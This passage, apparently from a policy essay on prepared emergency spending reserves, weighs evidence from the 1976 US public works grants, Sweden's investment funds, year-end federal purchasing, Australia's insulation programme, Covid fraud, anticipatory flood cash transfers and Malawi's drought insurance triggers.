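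Estimates of how much construction Local Public Works added vary widely. Hall relied on a survey by the consultants Abt Associates of 100 governments with 253 projects. In the survey, 21% of the grant money went to projects that towns would have built within the year anyway. Towns spent a little over half of the freed money on other construction, which left net displacement of 9%. The grants also attracted extra local money worth 10% of their value, so each federal dollar produced $1.01 of building (100 − 9 + 10 = 101).

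Another firm, Chase Econometrics, put displacement at 20% and estimated that the programme also crowded out private investment worth 9%. Hall acknowledged that published estimates for public works ran from 9% to 65%. At 65%, a $6 billion programme adds only $2.1 billion of building. OMB's staff calculated that a year of work for one person, counting jobs at suppliers and shops as well as on site, costs about $22,000 if displacement is 15% and about $53,500 if it is 65%.

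The low estimate is somewhat suspect because it relies on governments' own accounts of what they would have done without the money. A mayor whose town was given a fire station has little reason to say that the town would have built it anyway. Displaced money can still help a town through a recession, even if it adds little construction. Hall said that some towns used it to avoid raising taxes or cutting services.

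Requiring projects to be ready makes displacement worse. Roger Vaughan, a Citibank economist who testified after Hall, pointed out that when grants go only to projects that can start within two or three months, local governments put forward the ones they were about to pay for themselves. A project with finished drawings, permits and land is usually near the front of the queue already. Ready projects therefore let a reserve act fast, but they also make it more likely that the money funds work that would have happened anyway. Stocking the reserve with good projects that the town has definitely postponed would avoid this, but it is harder than stocking it with whatever is ready.

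### Waiting for the grant

Edward Gramlich, an economist at the University of Michigan, thought the 1976 programme had stopped local governments from building while they waited to see whether they would win funding, which he considered worse than displacing spending.

*State and Local Budgets the Day after It Rained* (Gramlich, 1978) examines a puzzling fall in state and local construction spending. Between late 1975 and early 1977, it fell by 31% per person after inflation, even though incomes and federal grants were rising and borrowing was getting cheaper. Gramlich fitted equations to state and local budgets from 1954 to 1974, using income, interest rates, federal grants and similar variables, then used them to predict 1975 to 1977. The equations predicted everyday spending and taxes to within a few per cent, but construction spending was as much as $16 billion a year below the prediction.

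He considered several likely causes of the fall. It affected schools, highways and sewers about equally, so fewer children could not be the only cause. Only a handful of states had new environmental laws, and opponents challenged only about 5% of projects there. Higher borrowing costs for risky cities after New York's financial crisis could explain less than $2 billion of the fall, and a slower response to income about $1 billion.

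The remaining explanation for the shortfall in construction was the Local Public Works Act, which may have led governments to postpone projects while they waited for federal money. The federal government would pay the full cost, but only projects that could start within 90 days were eligible, and for months nobody knew who would get the money. Governments applied for $22 billion when $2 billion was available. Congress then debated a further $4 billion, which it limited to governments that had already applied. The shortfall began in mid-1976, as the bill neared passage, and was largest between the two rounds of funding. Gramlich suggested that the $2 billion programme might have postponed as much as $22 billion of public spending.

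A town might have had good financial reason to wait. Applications totaled $22 billion and only $2 billion was available, so the average chance of a grant was about 9%. For a $1 million project, that chance was worth roughly $90,000, so waiting made sense unless a six-month delay would cost the town more than that.

Waiting for the bill fits the timing of the fall in public construction better than its size, though Gramlich admitted in a footnote that contracts had started falling in the second half of 1975, before the bill was an imminent possibility. Arthur Okun, another economist, made a stronger objection when the paper was discussed. Even if governments would otherwise have launched all $22 billion of projects in the second half of 1976, he argued, quick projects spend their money so slowly that the gap in early 1977 would have been at most $5 billion, against the $16 billion that needed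 explaining. Others present thought New York's crisis had frightened cities more than interest rates could show. Okun's figure is probably best read as a ceiling, so waiting could explain up to a third of the fall, and Gramlich's $22 billion is too high.

Even a smaller effect would matter, but Hall's survey could not have detected it because Abt interviewed only governments that won grants. Most of the waiting would have happened among rejected applicants, who held back projects for months and then had to start again. By July 1977, according to the court in *Fredericks v. Kreps*, the agency had approved 2,001 applications and turned down more than 22,000.

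Any reserve that people know about can have the same effect if somebody else is paying. A town that expects Washington to pay for its ten road repairs in the next recession has a reason not to do them this year. OMB's staff made the same point about standby programmes in 1979, although they noted that towns might also rush projects forward to qualify. Gramlich blamed the combination of secrecy about who would get money, the preference for projects already conceived, and the very high federal share. A reserve can be designed to change at least two of these features. Its administrators can publish each town's allocation in advance, as eventually happened in the second round through what were called planning targets, and they can make the town pay part of the bill. A town that pays for its own reserve has no outside grant to wait for.

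### Sweden's investment funds

Sweden tried to get private firms to delay investment until the economy was weak. From 1938, and on a larger scale after a reform in 1955, a company could put part of its profits into an investment fund before tax. It had to deposit a share of the money at the central bank, and that share earned no interest. When the authorities judged that the economy was weak, they released the funds. Firms that spent the money on approved building or equipment during the release period never paid tax on it, but firms that withdrew it without permission did.

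The arrangement had several features of a pre-approved reserve. The money was already there, the law already allowed its use, and firms chose the projects, so parliament didn't have to choose them in a crisis. Because the firms were spending largely their own money, they had good reason to check that a new factory was worth building. But the arrangement had no list of vetted projects. It also had no automatic trigger, so officials decided each time whether conditions were bad enough to use the money.

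The aim here was to move investment from one year to another, so the behaviour Gramlich complained about was partly a success. If a firm delays a warehouse from an overheated year to a slack one, total building over the decade stays the same but construction workers have steadier employment. American towns did the reverse, holding back work in 1976, when builders were idle, and releasing it in 1978, when builders were busy.

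The releases around 1960 gave the funds a good reputation abroad, although it was hard to tell how much of the building work would have happened at the same time without the tax relief. During the 1970s the authorities released funds so often that firms could treat them as a permanent tax break, and Sweden abolished the scheme in the tax reform at the start of the 1990s. Firms have no reason to move work into a recession when a reserve is nearly always open. The section "How the trigger is set, and how it errs" discusses triggers of this kind further.

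### Haughwout's proposal against this record

Haughwout's plan for automatic infrastructure grants addresses several of these failures. States would not wait two years for Congress, because the law, money and plans would already be in place. Projects would have to be able to spend half their money within a year, which is a stricter test than the 90-day start because it measures when the money reaches people. This rule would also exclude many projects. In OMB's model, the Local Public Works mix had spent less than half its money after 15 months of construction, so a typical set of projects from 1977 would fail. The catalogue would have to favour repairs and small works.

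Like the Swedish funds, the plan partly shifts the timing of spending. The four years of halved budgets take back $4 billion of the extra $8 billion released in a recession, so about half of the extra building is brought forward from the recovery, when contractors should be busier.

Displacement is the weaker point. A state that knows its bridge is in the catalogue, with a high benefit-cost ratio and a federal grant available, may postpone the repair. Publishing the ranking would reduce the uncertainty that Gramlich described, but states at the top of the list would also learn that they would probably gain by waiting. Requiring states to maintain their own spending would help if officials could enforce it during a recession, when falling revenue gives governors a good excuse to cut.

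Congress could have tried the idea in the Infrastructure Investment and Jobs Act, which it passed in November 2021. But the law set highway funding by fiscal year for five years, with no provision to bring money forward if unemployment rose.

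## Whether haste makes spending worse

The case for a reserve also requires that hurried spending produce worse results, since a public works programme can start late and still build good roads. The best statistical evidence on this comes from routine US government purchasing, not from crises. Each year, most federal agencies must commit their budget by 30 September or return the uncommitted money to the Treasury.

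### The last week of September

In *Do Expiring Budgets Lead to Wasteful Year-End Spending?*, Liebman and Mahoney (2013) examined nearly all federal contracts from 2004 to 2009, a total of 14.6 million purchases worth $2.6 trillion. Agencies spent 8.7% of the money in the last week of the fiscal year, 4.9 times the average for the other weeks. All the major agencies had a year-end surge. A former procurement officer on the West Coast told Liebman and Mahoney that he got a call at 9pm every 30 September, when the fiscal year had just ended in the east, asking whether he could use some money in the three hours he had left.

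Officials can prepare purchases in case money is left over, so a surge in spending does not prove waste. To measure quality, Liebman and Mahoney used 686 large information technology projects that the government tracked on a public website, with planned spending totaling $130 billion. Each project had a rating from 0 to 10 that averaged three scores: how close it was to its planned cost, how late it was, and how the agency's chief information officer judged its prospects. If the officer's score was lower than the average, it replaced the average.

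Projects that began in the last week of the year did much worse. Projects rated below 4 received 48.7% of the money in that week, compared with 8.6% in the rest of the year. A gap of about one point on the ten-point scale remained after controlling for the year, the agency and the type of project. A few very large failures account for much of the difference in dollars. When each project is counted once, 10.6% of last-week projects were rated below the middle band, compared with 5.7% of the others.

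The gap comes entirely from the information officers' judgement, since the cost and lateness scores were about the same. That is a little worrying, because an officer who remembers that a project began in the September rush might mark it down for that alone. But the gap was similar for officers who had arrived recently and were less likely to remember. It was also about the same size within individual contracting offices, so bad offices that leave everything until September don't explain it. The website listed only active projects, so it probably left out some of the worst ones, which agencies had already cancelled.

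Since 1992, the Department of Justice has been able to carry over some unspent money for IT and related projects for up to five years. It made 3.4% of its IT purchases in the last week of the fiscal year, compared with 9.3% of its other purchases. Other agencies made 12.1% of their IT purchases that week, compared with 8.5% of their other purchases. Relative to that pattern, carry-over reduced the department's last-week share of IT purchases by 9.5 percentage points ((9.3 − 3.4) + (12.1 − 8.5) = 9.5). This is good evidence that expiry causes the year-end rush. The evidence on quality is far weaker, because only one of the department's 15 IT projects on the website began in the last week, though it had the highest rating of the 15.

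Liebman and Mahoney also simulated what would happen if every agency could carry over unspent money. They estimated that Congress could cut budgets by 13% and still get the same value. The estimate assumes that Congress wouldn't take back the money agencies saved, and that agencies don't need a deadline to finish their work.

Some of the figures differ between versions. In the working paper, including its 2018 revision, the odds of a lower rating are 2.2 to 5.6 times higher for last-week projects. The American Economic Association's *Use it or lose it* (2017), which describes the published article, gives "at least 2.3 times". It also reports that 25.79% of last-week projects got the lowest ratings, against 3.04% of others. The working paper weights the chart behind those percentages by dollars, so they probably describe shares of spending rather than of projects, with a stricter cut-off than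 the 48.7% above.

The estimates for partial carry-over vary more. In the 2013 text, Liebman and Mahoney estimated that a three-month grace period would achieve almost three-quarters of the full gain. The revised text gives 66% for two months and 90% for four, which is consistent with the earlier estimate. NBER's *Use-It-or-Lose-It Budget Rules* (2014), a summary for general readers, gives 90% for three months, which looks like a mistake.

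### How an expiry date causes haste

Agencies rush to spend because they were cautious earlier. An agency doesn't know in January what it will need in August, so it holds some money back. If the need never comes, the agency has to spend that money before it expires.

Liebman and Mahoney's model divides the year into two halves. Spending x in one half is worth α·v(x), where α measures how pressing that half's needs turn out to be. Each extra dollar adds less value than the one before. The agency learns α for the first half but has to guess it for the second.

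Suppose the budget is $100 million, v is the logarithm, and α is equally likely to be 0.5 or 1.5, with an average of 1. The agency's best choice is then to spend 100 × α ÷ (α + 1) in the first half, which is $33 million if needs are slack and $60 million if they are pressing. That averages about $47 million, which leaves $53 million for the second half. If needs are slack in both halves, the agency spends $33 million in the first and $67 million in the second, though needs are no greater. Its last dollar in September then does half as much good as its last dollar in the first half.

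In this example the September projects are worse because the good ones have run out, not because anyone skips a check. Agencies may also save their least important ideas for September and fund them only if money remains. Haste in the strict sense occurs when overworked staff give each project less attention, and Liebman and Mahoney found some signs of this. The share of contract spending that was open to competition but drew only one bid rose by 1.7 percentage points, from a base of 20%. Officials also made slightly more use of contracts that pay by the hour, which they often choose when they have no time to specify the work. But the economists could not say how much of the fall in quality came from rushed work and how much from weak projects.

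The deadline also changes what agencies buy. The surge was especially large in building repairs, furniture, office equipment and IT, where officials have some freedom over timing. OMB had a similar worry about a cap on project size, because a rule that rewards speed can distract officials from asking whether anyone needs the project.

A reserve with an expiry date could therefore cause the haste it is meant to prevent. If a town's recession money lapses every June, the council has a reason to claim there is a recession before then so it can spend the money. A deadline for using money after its release, like the one for highway money in the 2009 Recovery Act, can have a similar effect. Haughwout's plan avoids some of this pressure because unspent money stays in the reserve.

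But Congress may be tempted to take back money that never expires. If it cuts an agency's next budget by whatever the agency saved, the agency has no reason to save, and carry-over achieves nothing. In 2008, Senator Tom Coburn complained that the Justice Department was rolling over "unneeded and unspent money" instead of returning it to taxpayers.

### What a year-end deadline leaves open

Year-end spending in September is a poor guide to emergency spending because everyone knows the deadline years ahead, and large contracts usually take weeks or months to prepare. In an earthquake or a bank run, officials may have to buy things they have never bought before, and they could check those purchases much less carefully than they would in a normal September.

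Spending could also be worth much more in an emergency. In the model, the worst waste comes in quiet years, when few needs have appeared and a lot of money is left. In an emergency, α is high, so even a badly managed project may be worth having. A late software upgrade does an agency little harm, but a patient can die if a ventilator arrives late. The September evidence supports the premise that rushed spending is worse on average, at least for large IT projects. It can't show how much worse emergency spending is, or whether waiting would have been better. Programmes that governments designed during a crisis are more useful for answering those questions.

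### Australia's home insulation programme

On a Friday afternoon in late January 2009, as the financial crisis spread, two officials in Australia's environment department got calls giving them until Monday to design and cost a national programme to insulate ceilings. According to *The Best Laid Plans* (Padula, 2017), a teaching case that draws on the later royal commission, they were told that the programme should run for two years from 1 July, that householders should pay nothing, and that they must not consult the insulation industry.

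The two officials' plan was more careful than this suggests. They recommended a five-year rollout, starting region by region so that they could fix problems before going national. Large firms would bid for regional contracts, hire smaller local firms, and make sure that installers had training before they started. The officials listed six main difficulties, including price rises, shortages, fraud and the strain of sudden growth on a shrinking industry. They did not list injury to installers, although one of them later said that safety would have been a primary concern under the contracts.

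The plan for a five-year rollout apparently never reached the ministers who made the decision. On 3 February the prime minister, Kevin Rudd, announced a A$2.7 billion programme for up to 2.2 million homes over two and a half years. Householders could arrange the work immediately and claim the money back, although the full programme would not begin for another five months. Instead of the regional contracts, the government adopted what The Conversation's *Insulation royal commission exposes fatal market flaws* calls a laissez-faire model, in which start-up companies could do the work in return for an easily obtained rebate.

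Officials had warnings before July. A deputy secretary of the department recalled being seriously concerned and called the timetable "horrendous". The law firm Minter Ellison suggested extending the interim phase by three months. In its report, an Australian Senate committee treated this as a clear warning and called haste a major cause of the later problems. Yet the main instruction to the official overseeing the whole stimulus was to "break red tape". According to SBS's *Batts staffers saw rollout as inflexible*, the royal commission found that public servants wrongly believed the start date was not negotiable.

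The industry had been insulating about 70,000 existing homes a year. In the full phase, which began in July and lasted under eight months, the government made about 1.16 million payments worth A$1.45 billion, according to the ANAO, the national audit office. At the old rate, that much work would have taken more than sixteen years.

Four young installers died between October 2009 and February 2010. Climate Control News' *Insulation program represents a litany of failures* reports that three died from electric shocks and one from heat exhaustion, and that there were 224 house fires. The government ended the programme on 19 February 2010. The deaths alone were enough to condemn the programme, but the number of fires is hard to interpret without knowing how many those houses would normally have had.

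Ian Hanger, who led the royal commission, reported in 2014 that the four men would not have died if the government had properly designed and run the programme, according to The Conversation's *Royal Commission says insulation deaths were fault of the government's program*. But he did not blame haste alone, calling the causes "multifactorial" and identifying seven significant failings. *Royal Commission Says Home Insulation Program Was Poorly Planned And Poorly Implemented* (2014) lists among them the conflict between insulating homes and stimulating the economy, and the department's lack of capacity for so large a programme.

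Menadue (2014), in *The Royal Commission into the Home Insulation Program*, disputed his account of the cause, arguing that the federal government had taken responsibility for situations it could never have prevented. Workplace safety was mainly a matter for the states, and employers already had a legal duty to protect their workers. This objection has some merit, but it also means that the federal government was relying on state inspectors, who mostly acted after accidents or tip-offs, to cope with a boom it had created.

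### Which failures advance vetting would have prevented

The electrical danger was the easiest to find in advance. Roof spaces are full of wiring, some of it as old as the house, and metal foil conducts electricity. The national standard for installing insulation was 17 years old and did not cover foil. The Canberra Times' *Risky business* says foil insulation contributed to the deaths and the government should have banned it much earlier. A reviewer with a few unhurried months and permission to talk to installers would very likely have excluded foil, or at least required them to switch off the power.

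The training problem could also have been fixed. Only South Australia had licensing rules aimed at insulation firms, and elsewhere anyone could install insulation. A government that prepared early could have required training in its contracts, as the two officials proposed, and asked the states to plan for inspections.

Vetting would have helped less with the sudden growth. A programme that is safe with 200 established firms may not be safe with thousands of newcomers, and a desk review can't show whether it will be. The region-by-region trial might have shown this, but a trial takes time. A town with ten road repairs on its list has the same problem if every nearby town releases its list in the same month. Somebody has to check whether there are enough competent crews for all the repairs, as well as whether each project is sound.

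It is much less clear that vetting would have changed the decision itself. The department already had a fairly advanced proposal to send trained assessors into homes before householders could get money for energy-saving products. The prime minister's department asked instead for a single measure that could start quickly and employ many low-skilled workers. Insulation suited this because the industry had little regulation and few barriers to entry, but those conditions also helped make it dangerous at that scale. If the safer plan had already been vetted, ministers might have found it easier to choose, but they could still have rejected it.

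### What Britain lost in the pandemic

The British government spent far more, and just as fast, in the Covid-19 pandemic. Its *Government Response to the Final Report of the Covid Counter Fraud Commissioner* (2026) puts total pandemic spending at about £380 billion and the loss to fraud and error at £10.9 billion, or 2.9% of that spending. The government had recovered £1.8 billion of the loss by June 2026. Its fraud authority thinks the true loss is probably higher.

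Employment schemes, such as the furlough payments that covered idle workers' wages, accounted for £5 billion of the £11 billion loss, according to AGCC's *Most of £11bn Covid fraud scheme beyond recovery, report finds*. Lenders have flagged almost £1.9 billion as suspected fraud in one government-backed loan scheme for small businesses. The commissioner, Tom Hayhoe, found that public bodies lacked the capability, capacity and legal powers to deal with fraud, and that nobody had challenged key decisions hard enough.

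Poor purchasing can waste money without any fraud, as when a health department pays an honest supplier for gowns that nobody will wear. The official estimate covers fraud and error, although the law firm Hogan Lovells' *Final Report of the COVID-19 Counter-Fraud Commissioner* describes the same £10.9 billion as "fraud, error and waste". One department cancelled £0.7 billion of orders for protective equipment after finding that it had ordered too much, according to Caithness Business' *Pursuing Recoveries and Preventing Reoccurrence*, a secondary account. Cancelling those orders may have saved money, so the figure is weak evidence of how much officials wasted on equipment they kept.

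The 2.9% also does not measure the cost of haste, because governments lose money to fraud and error in calm years too. Estimating that cost would require comparing the 2.9% with the loss on similar schemes that had normal checks. Still, Hayhoe's findings suggest specific controls that officials could have prepared, such as data-sharing agreements between departments.

He recommended that the Treasury and the fraud authority design economic support schemes for future crises, build fraud controls into them, and test them in exercises. This is close to a pre-approved reserve of programmes, though without money or a trigger. The government says it accepts the recommendation, but in its detailed reply it mainly promises to review existing playbooks and improve their guidance. Officials can use a playbook to design a good scheme, but they still have to design it during the emergency.

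### A fast programme that did well

Fast Grants is a useful counterexample because nobody prepared it in advance. In April 2020, an economist, a technology entrepreneur and a bioengineer set up a donor-funded programme for Covid-19 research in ten days. The application took under 30 minutes, and the organisers aimed to decide within 48 hours and pay within a week. They received 4,000 applications in the first week.

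The founders later surveyed the scientists they had funded and published the results in Marginal Revolution's *What we learned doing Fast Grants* (2021). Of those scientists, 64% said the work would not have happened without the grant, and 32% said the grant had sped it up by a few months. One grant went to SalivaDirect, a spit test from Yale University, whose researchers could not get timely money from their own school of public health. Research Money's *A philanthropy-backed experiment in fast, flexible funding for COVID-19 delivered results* reported a year and a half later that some of the biggest bets had changed how doctors detect, track and treat COVID-19.

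This is encouraging but fairly weak evidence. Scientists have good reason to praise a funder who paid them quickly. The survey had no comparison group, and its questions covered speed and whether the work would have happened without the grant, not the quality of the results. We also can't tell from a few famous successes how many grants produced nothing.

Even so, the scheme probably did well because it had advantages that Australia's insulation programme lacked. The applicants already knew how to run a laboratory, so the funders could rely on years of training and hiring that other people had done. The funders also kept a check on each project, however brief. If a study failed, the loss was mostly one grant and some of a scientist's time. Other pandemic research relied on protocols that scientists had written beforehand (see "Whether advance vetting still holds when the shock comes").

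### The cost of delay against the cost of error

An extra check during a crisis is worth making if it saves more than is lost through the delay. This is the case when S × (p − q) is greater than D × t, where S is the sum to be spent, p is the share lost without the check, q is the share lost with it, D is the benefit lost in each week of delay, and t is the delay in weeks.

If better checks had halved Britain's loss, they would have saved about £5.5 billion. If each pound of the £380 billion did a pound's worth of good, spread evenly over two years, each week of delay would have cost about £3.7 billion. The checks would then have been worth it only if they delayed spending by less than about ten days. The real limit could have been shorter in March 2020, when employers were deciding within days whom to lay off. Delay is also a problem in research. The Federation of American Scientists' *Enabling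 Faster Funding Timelines in the National Institutes of Health* contrasts Fast Grants, which took days, with the yearly funding cycles of the main American funder of medical research.

This is the best argument for checking in advance. If officials had agreed the data-sharing rules in 2019, they could have saved much of the £5.5 billion with almost no delay. That saving must be weighed against the cost of preparing schemes that may never be used, but even a fairly modest check is worth making when t is close to zero.

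Weighing speed against care is harder when a mistake can kill someone. Australia would have lost some jobs by taking more time during a downturn, but the government could have supported those workers in other ways, while it could not undo the deaths. Speed also made the mistakes harder to catch, because thousands of crews were repeating them in different roofs before anyone had studied the first accidents. When time is short, officials should probably check for irreversible harm first and accept more risk on a small research grant that they can decline to renew.

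## How the trigger is set, and how it errs

Checking projects in advance saves time in a crisis only if somebody then opens the reserve. An institution can make opening it depend on a measured index, an expert declaration or a political decision. Disaster relief agencies have tried all three. Their experience is more useful than the experience of public works programs, because floods and droughts are more frequent than recessions and forecasters can often predict them.

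### Three kinds of trigger

With a measured index, the reserve opens when a number, such as a river's height or the unemployment rate, crosses a threshold agreed beforehand. An index is usually quick because nobody has to hold a meeting. It also resists pressure well, as long as the people who want the money can't influence the number. However, it covers only what its designers chose to measure. *The wrong model for resilience* (Reeves, 2017), a report for the campaign group ActionAid, describes a four-year scheme in which Malawi bought protection tied to a national average drought index. The country had droughts, but the scheme never paid because enough rain in one region always offset drought in another. Designers also need a record of similar events to set the threshold, which makes AI incident thresholds hard to set (see "Prepared measures for an AI emergency").

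With an expert declaration, specialists examine the evidence and announce whether the crisis has arrived. Congress gave the American stabilization board this job in 1931. Experts can consider things an index leaves out, such as food prices or damage from the previous year's flood. But they need time to collect evidence, and they may have interests of their own. An aid agency that helps count the hungry also has to raise money to feed them, so it has some reason to prefer a high count.

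A political decision can take as little as an afternoon and draw on any information, but it is the trigger least protected from pressure. Officials may release money too readily, as Swedish officials did with the investment funds. A government that fears looking incompetent may instead wait too long.

Malawi had all three kinds of trigger in the drought of 2015–16. The president declared an emergency in April 2016. In May, an official committee working with UN agencies and charities estimated that 6.5 million people would need food aid. An insurance index should have released money the same month, but its first reading gave no payout, and the money arrived only in January 2017. This is the reverse of the order one would expect. But this one drought can't show which kind of trigger is generally fastest, because it had hit 24 of the country's 28 districts and the president had little reason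 to hesitate.

### From forecast to payment in Bangladesh

Aid agencies call help anticipatory action when they agree on it beforehand and deliver it just before a forecast disaster or its worst effects. The 2020 payments in Bangladesh followed such a plan. *The Importance of Being Early?* (Pople, Hill and colleagues, 2026) describes how it worked.

The agencies agreed in advance who would receive help, in what form, and which forecasts would trigger it. The UN's emergency fund, CERF, committed the money. The forecasts were for one measuring station on the Jamuna River, and the plan had two thresholds.

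The readiness trigger used a forecast about ten days ahead. It required a more than 50% chance that the river would carry over 100,000 cubic metres a second, roughly a one-in-five-year flow, for three days in a row. The forecast met this condition on 4 July. The World Food Programme then chose the areas to help, took names from existing lists of poor households because pandemic rules limited travel, and telephoned people to confirm their details. It aimed to help 40,000 households and reached 38,000.

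The activation trigger committed the agency to pay if the water was forecast, five days ahead, to rise 0.85 metres above the government's danger level. The forecast reached that point on 11 July. Three days later the agency sent the first payments by mobile phone, and more than half the recipients got their money that day. Each household received 4,500 taka, about two weeks' spending on food. Anticipation Hub's *Generating evidence on the impact of WFP's anticipatory cash transfers* gives the value as $53. On average the cash arrived seven days before the water peaked in the recipient's area, although one group waited until 30 July.

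The trigger worked well, but the agency did part of the preparation in a hurry after it fired. Sixteen companies in Bangladesh offered mobile payments, but the agency had time to sign a contract with only one, and households without a working account there got nothing. The agency reached 38,000 households and paid 23,434 of them. If it had signed contracts with two or three more companies in a quiet month, it probably could have paid many of the others.

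Agencies distinguish the money that sets up and strengthens plans from the money they commit in advance and spend when the trigger fires. Development Initiatives' *Pre-arranged finance for anticipatory action* calls these "build" and "fuel" funding. In 2023, plans around the world had $305 million of fuel funding available and paid out $198 million, up from $158 million available and $55 million paid out in 2022. Part of the growth comes from wider data collection, and even the 2023 total was less than 1% of international humanitarian aid.

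Donors tend to prefer paying for new plans to providing the fuel money, perhaps because they can announce a new plan, while fuel money can sit untouched for years. Development Initiatives also reports a shortage of money for up-to-date lists of recipients and early warning systems. If donors pay only to set plans up, many plans will be unable to pay anyone, or will pay people who moved away years ago.

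### Acting early and having a plan

The cash in Bangladesh seems to have helped. Pople and colleagues compared 6,803 households that the agency had selected for payment with 2,235 households from the same lists that missed out because they had no working account. Ten to twelve weeks later, 80% of the unpaid households said their children had eaten at least three meals the day before, and the share was about four percentage points higher among paid households. Life satisfaction was also 0.38 points higher on a ten-point scale, from a very low base of 2.0. Paid households were more likely to have moved their livestock to safety from the flood (about 21%, compared with 17% of the others).

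The largest effect was on hunger during the flood. In a smaller survey five months after the payments, 29% of households that had not received one recalled an adult going a whole day without eating. Households that had been paid were 62% less likely to report this. An earlier version of the research, *Anticipatory Cash Transfers in Climate Disaster Response* (Pople, Dercon and colleagues, 2021), reported a 36% reduction, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size.

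The study was not randomised. People with working accounts had slightly more schooling than the others, and they may have differed in ways the survey didn't cover. The payment could also have served as a warning, since only 60% of unpaid households said they had any warning of the flood. A bigger limitation is that the study compares cash with no cash, so it can't show whether early cash is better than late cash.

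Pople and colleagues tried to measure the effect of earlier payment by comparing households whose local flood peaked sooner or later after the first payment date. Each extra day before the peak was associated with slightly better results for children's meals and life satisfaction. But they tested eight outcomes, and neither result remained statistically significant after they corrected for testing that many. They now call the finding exploratory, though an earlier draft, *The Importance of Being Early* (Pople, Hill and colleagues, 2024), included the effect of acting one day earlier in its abstract.

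A newer trial, *Fast Action for Floods* (Christian, Dunsch and colleagues, 2025), is much better evidence on timing. It randomly assigned villages in Nepal and Bangladesh to receive the same sum at different times. The World Food Programme had chosen all the recipients before the flood, and everyone got the same warning.

| | Nepal, October 2022 | Bangladesh, July 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Villages | 138 | 300 |
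| Payment per household | $115 | $41 |
| Early group | From two days after the peak | Two days before the peak |
| Later group | About six weeks after the peak | About one month after the peak |
| Last group | None | About two months after the peak |

In the first survey, when only the early group had received its cash, about 76% of households in the later group had an acceptable diet, and the share in the early group was 4.2 percentage points higher. The early group also scored 6.8% lower on an index of harmful ways of coping with food shortages and had slightly better mental health. The two groups looked much the same after the later group received its cash, and almost no differences remained by the final survey.

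Christian and colleagues conclude that early payment is a pure gain, because the early group was better off sooner and no worse off afterwards. In Bangladesh, the second survey took place about six weeks after the early payment, and the early group was eating clearly better than the last group, which had not yet been paid. This helps to rule out the possibility that the groups ended up equal because the early cash had worn off and the late cash did little. The conclusion therefore seems right, although the gain was some weeks of better food and less distress, with no sign of a lasting change in income or assets.

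*Acting before disaster strikes*, by Burke, Balana and Clingain, reports a randomised study in north-east Nigeria. Households that got cash before a flood prepared more, invested more in productive assets and relied less on harmful ways of coping than those that got it after the flood peaked.

Reviewers of the wider evidence have been more cautious. *The evidence base on Anticipatory Action*, by Weingärtner, Pforr and Wilkinson, reviewed 25 documents before these trials reported. It found mostly positive effects on households but few useful comparisons, so it was unclear whether early action was better than doing something else at another time. It also noted that many early studies aimed to win over donors. The Centre for Disaster Protection's *The Impact of Pre-Arranged Disaster Finance*, which covers a broader group of schemes, calls the quality of the evidence "mixed". The newer trials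 provide fairly good evidence on timing, at least for cash and river floods.

They don't measure the benefit of having a plan, because both groups in each country had one. Even the later groups benefited, getting their money within two months of the flood peak, while unplanned aid from the same agency often takes two to three months. The best clue about planning comes from a comparison of only two floods in Bangladesh. Cash reached people about 100 days sooner in 2020 than in 2019, reportedly at half the operating cost. Agreed rules and committed money probably explain much of this improvement, since an agency could hardly raise funds and choose 23,000 households in three days.

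None of this research shows whether a plan leads to better spending, which is the main argument for a reserve. An agency giving out cash in a hurry has little opportunity to spend it badly, because each family decides what to buy. A town choosing road repairs has far more opportunity to choose badly, so good results from cash payments may not carry over. The trial also left out the risk that an agency paying before a flood may pay villages that stay dry. The World Food Programme acknowledges that early help can reach the wrong people more often.

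### Malawi's drought insurance

Malawi's drought is a clear case of basis risk, because the harm occurred and the trigger didn't fire.

The government had paid about $4.7 million for a drought policy from African Risk Capacity, an insurer linked to the African Union. The insurer's model used satellite rainfall data to work out whether a standard crop had received enough water. It then used information about poverty and farming to estimate how many people a shortfall would affect and what it would cost to help them. According to Reeves, the policy would pay up to $30 million if the model's estimates exceeded both 1.39 million people and $58.58 million.

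The model first estimated that 20,594 people were affected, so no payout was due. The official committee's figure was 6.5 million, over 300 times higher. This gap is too large to be explained by the fact that the committee counted everyone who needed food, including families still recovering from a bad harvest in 2015. The model had also placed the affected people in the centre of the country, while the committee found the worst hunger in the south.

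African Risk Capacity (2016) found that the satellite rainfall figures matched Malawi's own rain gauges. It then surveyed households with Malawian researchers and found that the error was in the choice of crop. The model was set for maize that takes 120 to 140 days to mature, but many farmers had switched to a type that takes 90 days. The faster maize has less time to recover from a dry spell when rain comes later, and that year's rain fell at the wrong times for it. With the right crop in the model, the estimate rose to about 2 million people, which was enough for a payout.

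The correction took months. Malawi had planned to receive the money in May and start distributing food by August. On 14 November the insurer announced a payout of about $8.1 million, but it still had to approve the government's plan for spending it. The money arrived eight months late and covered about 2% of the estimated $395 million cost of the response.

Reeves argues that the model had deeper faults because it ignored rises in food prices, the effects of earlier disasters, and the timing of dry spells within the growing season. According to VOA, the insurer rejected the report's findings and maintained that the model was sound once it had the right data. Each side has a point. One wrong assumption changed the estimate about a hundredfold, so it was clearly the main error, but the corrected figure was still less than a third of the committee's. Because a single input can change the estimate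 so much, somebody should check it before every season.

The insurer's own interim analysis suggested that the mistake arose because staff had concentrated on making the model reproduce past droughts and paid less attention to what farmers were growing now. A trigger can go out of date, just as a project's cost estimate can, and the error may stay hidden until a crisis.

There was also no agreed way to challenge a reading. A senior official told Reeves that the insurer's staff refused a review and that the government had to appeal to the board. The insurer denied that there was any negotiation. Germany, one of its main funders, insisted that the case not set a precedent for bargaining over payouts. That concern is reasonable, because an index no longer protects payouts from pressure if clients can reopen every result they dislike. But if the insurer refused all corrections, a typing error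 that blocked a payout would leave people hungry.

The parties could have avoided much of the dispute by agreeing on an appeal process beforehand. For example, if a field survey and the index differed by more than a factor of five, independent experts could have 30 days to check the inputs and the authority to order a payment. Reeves proposes a similar remedy, a separate fund that pays when the index misses a real crisis. Either arrangement keeps the speed of an index in ordinary cases and uses expert judgement for obvious failures.

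Malawi did not renew the policy for the following season. It later bought drought insurance again and received $11.2 million after another severe drought, as the Associated Press reported in *Malawi receives an insurance payout of $11.2 million for El Nino-linked drought* (2024). The payout shows that this kind of insurance can pay in a real drought, though the basis risk may remain.

### How often a good trigger is wrong

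A trigger can also fire when there is no shock, and this happens more often than most people expect. Suppose a town has a 10% chance of recession each year, and its trigger fires in 80% of recession years and 10% of other years. Over 100 years, it would fire in about 8 recession years and 9 other years, so slightly more than half of its firings would be false.

In an average century the town has 10 recessions, and the trigger catches 8 of them. It also fires in 9 of the 90 good years. The town therefore opens its reserve 17 times, and 9 of those releases, or about 53%, are false alarms, even though the trigger is right in 89 years out of 100.

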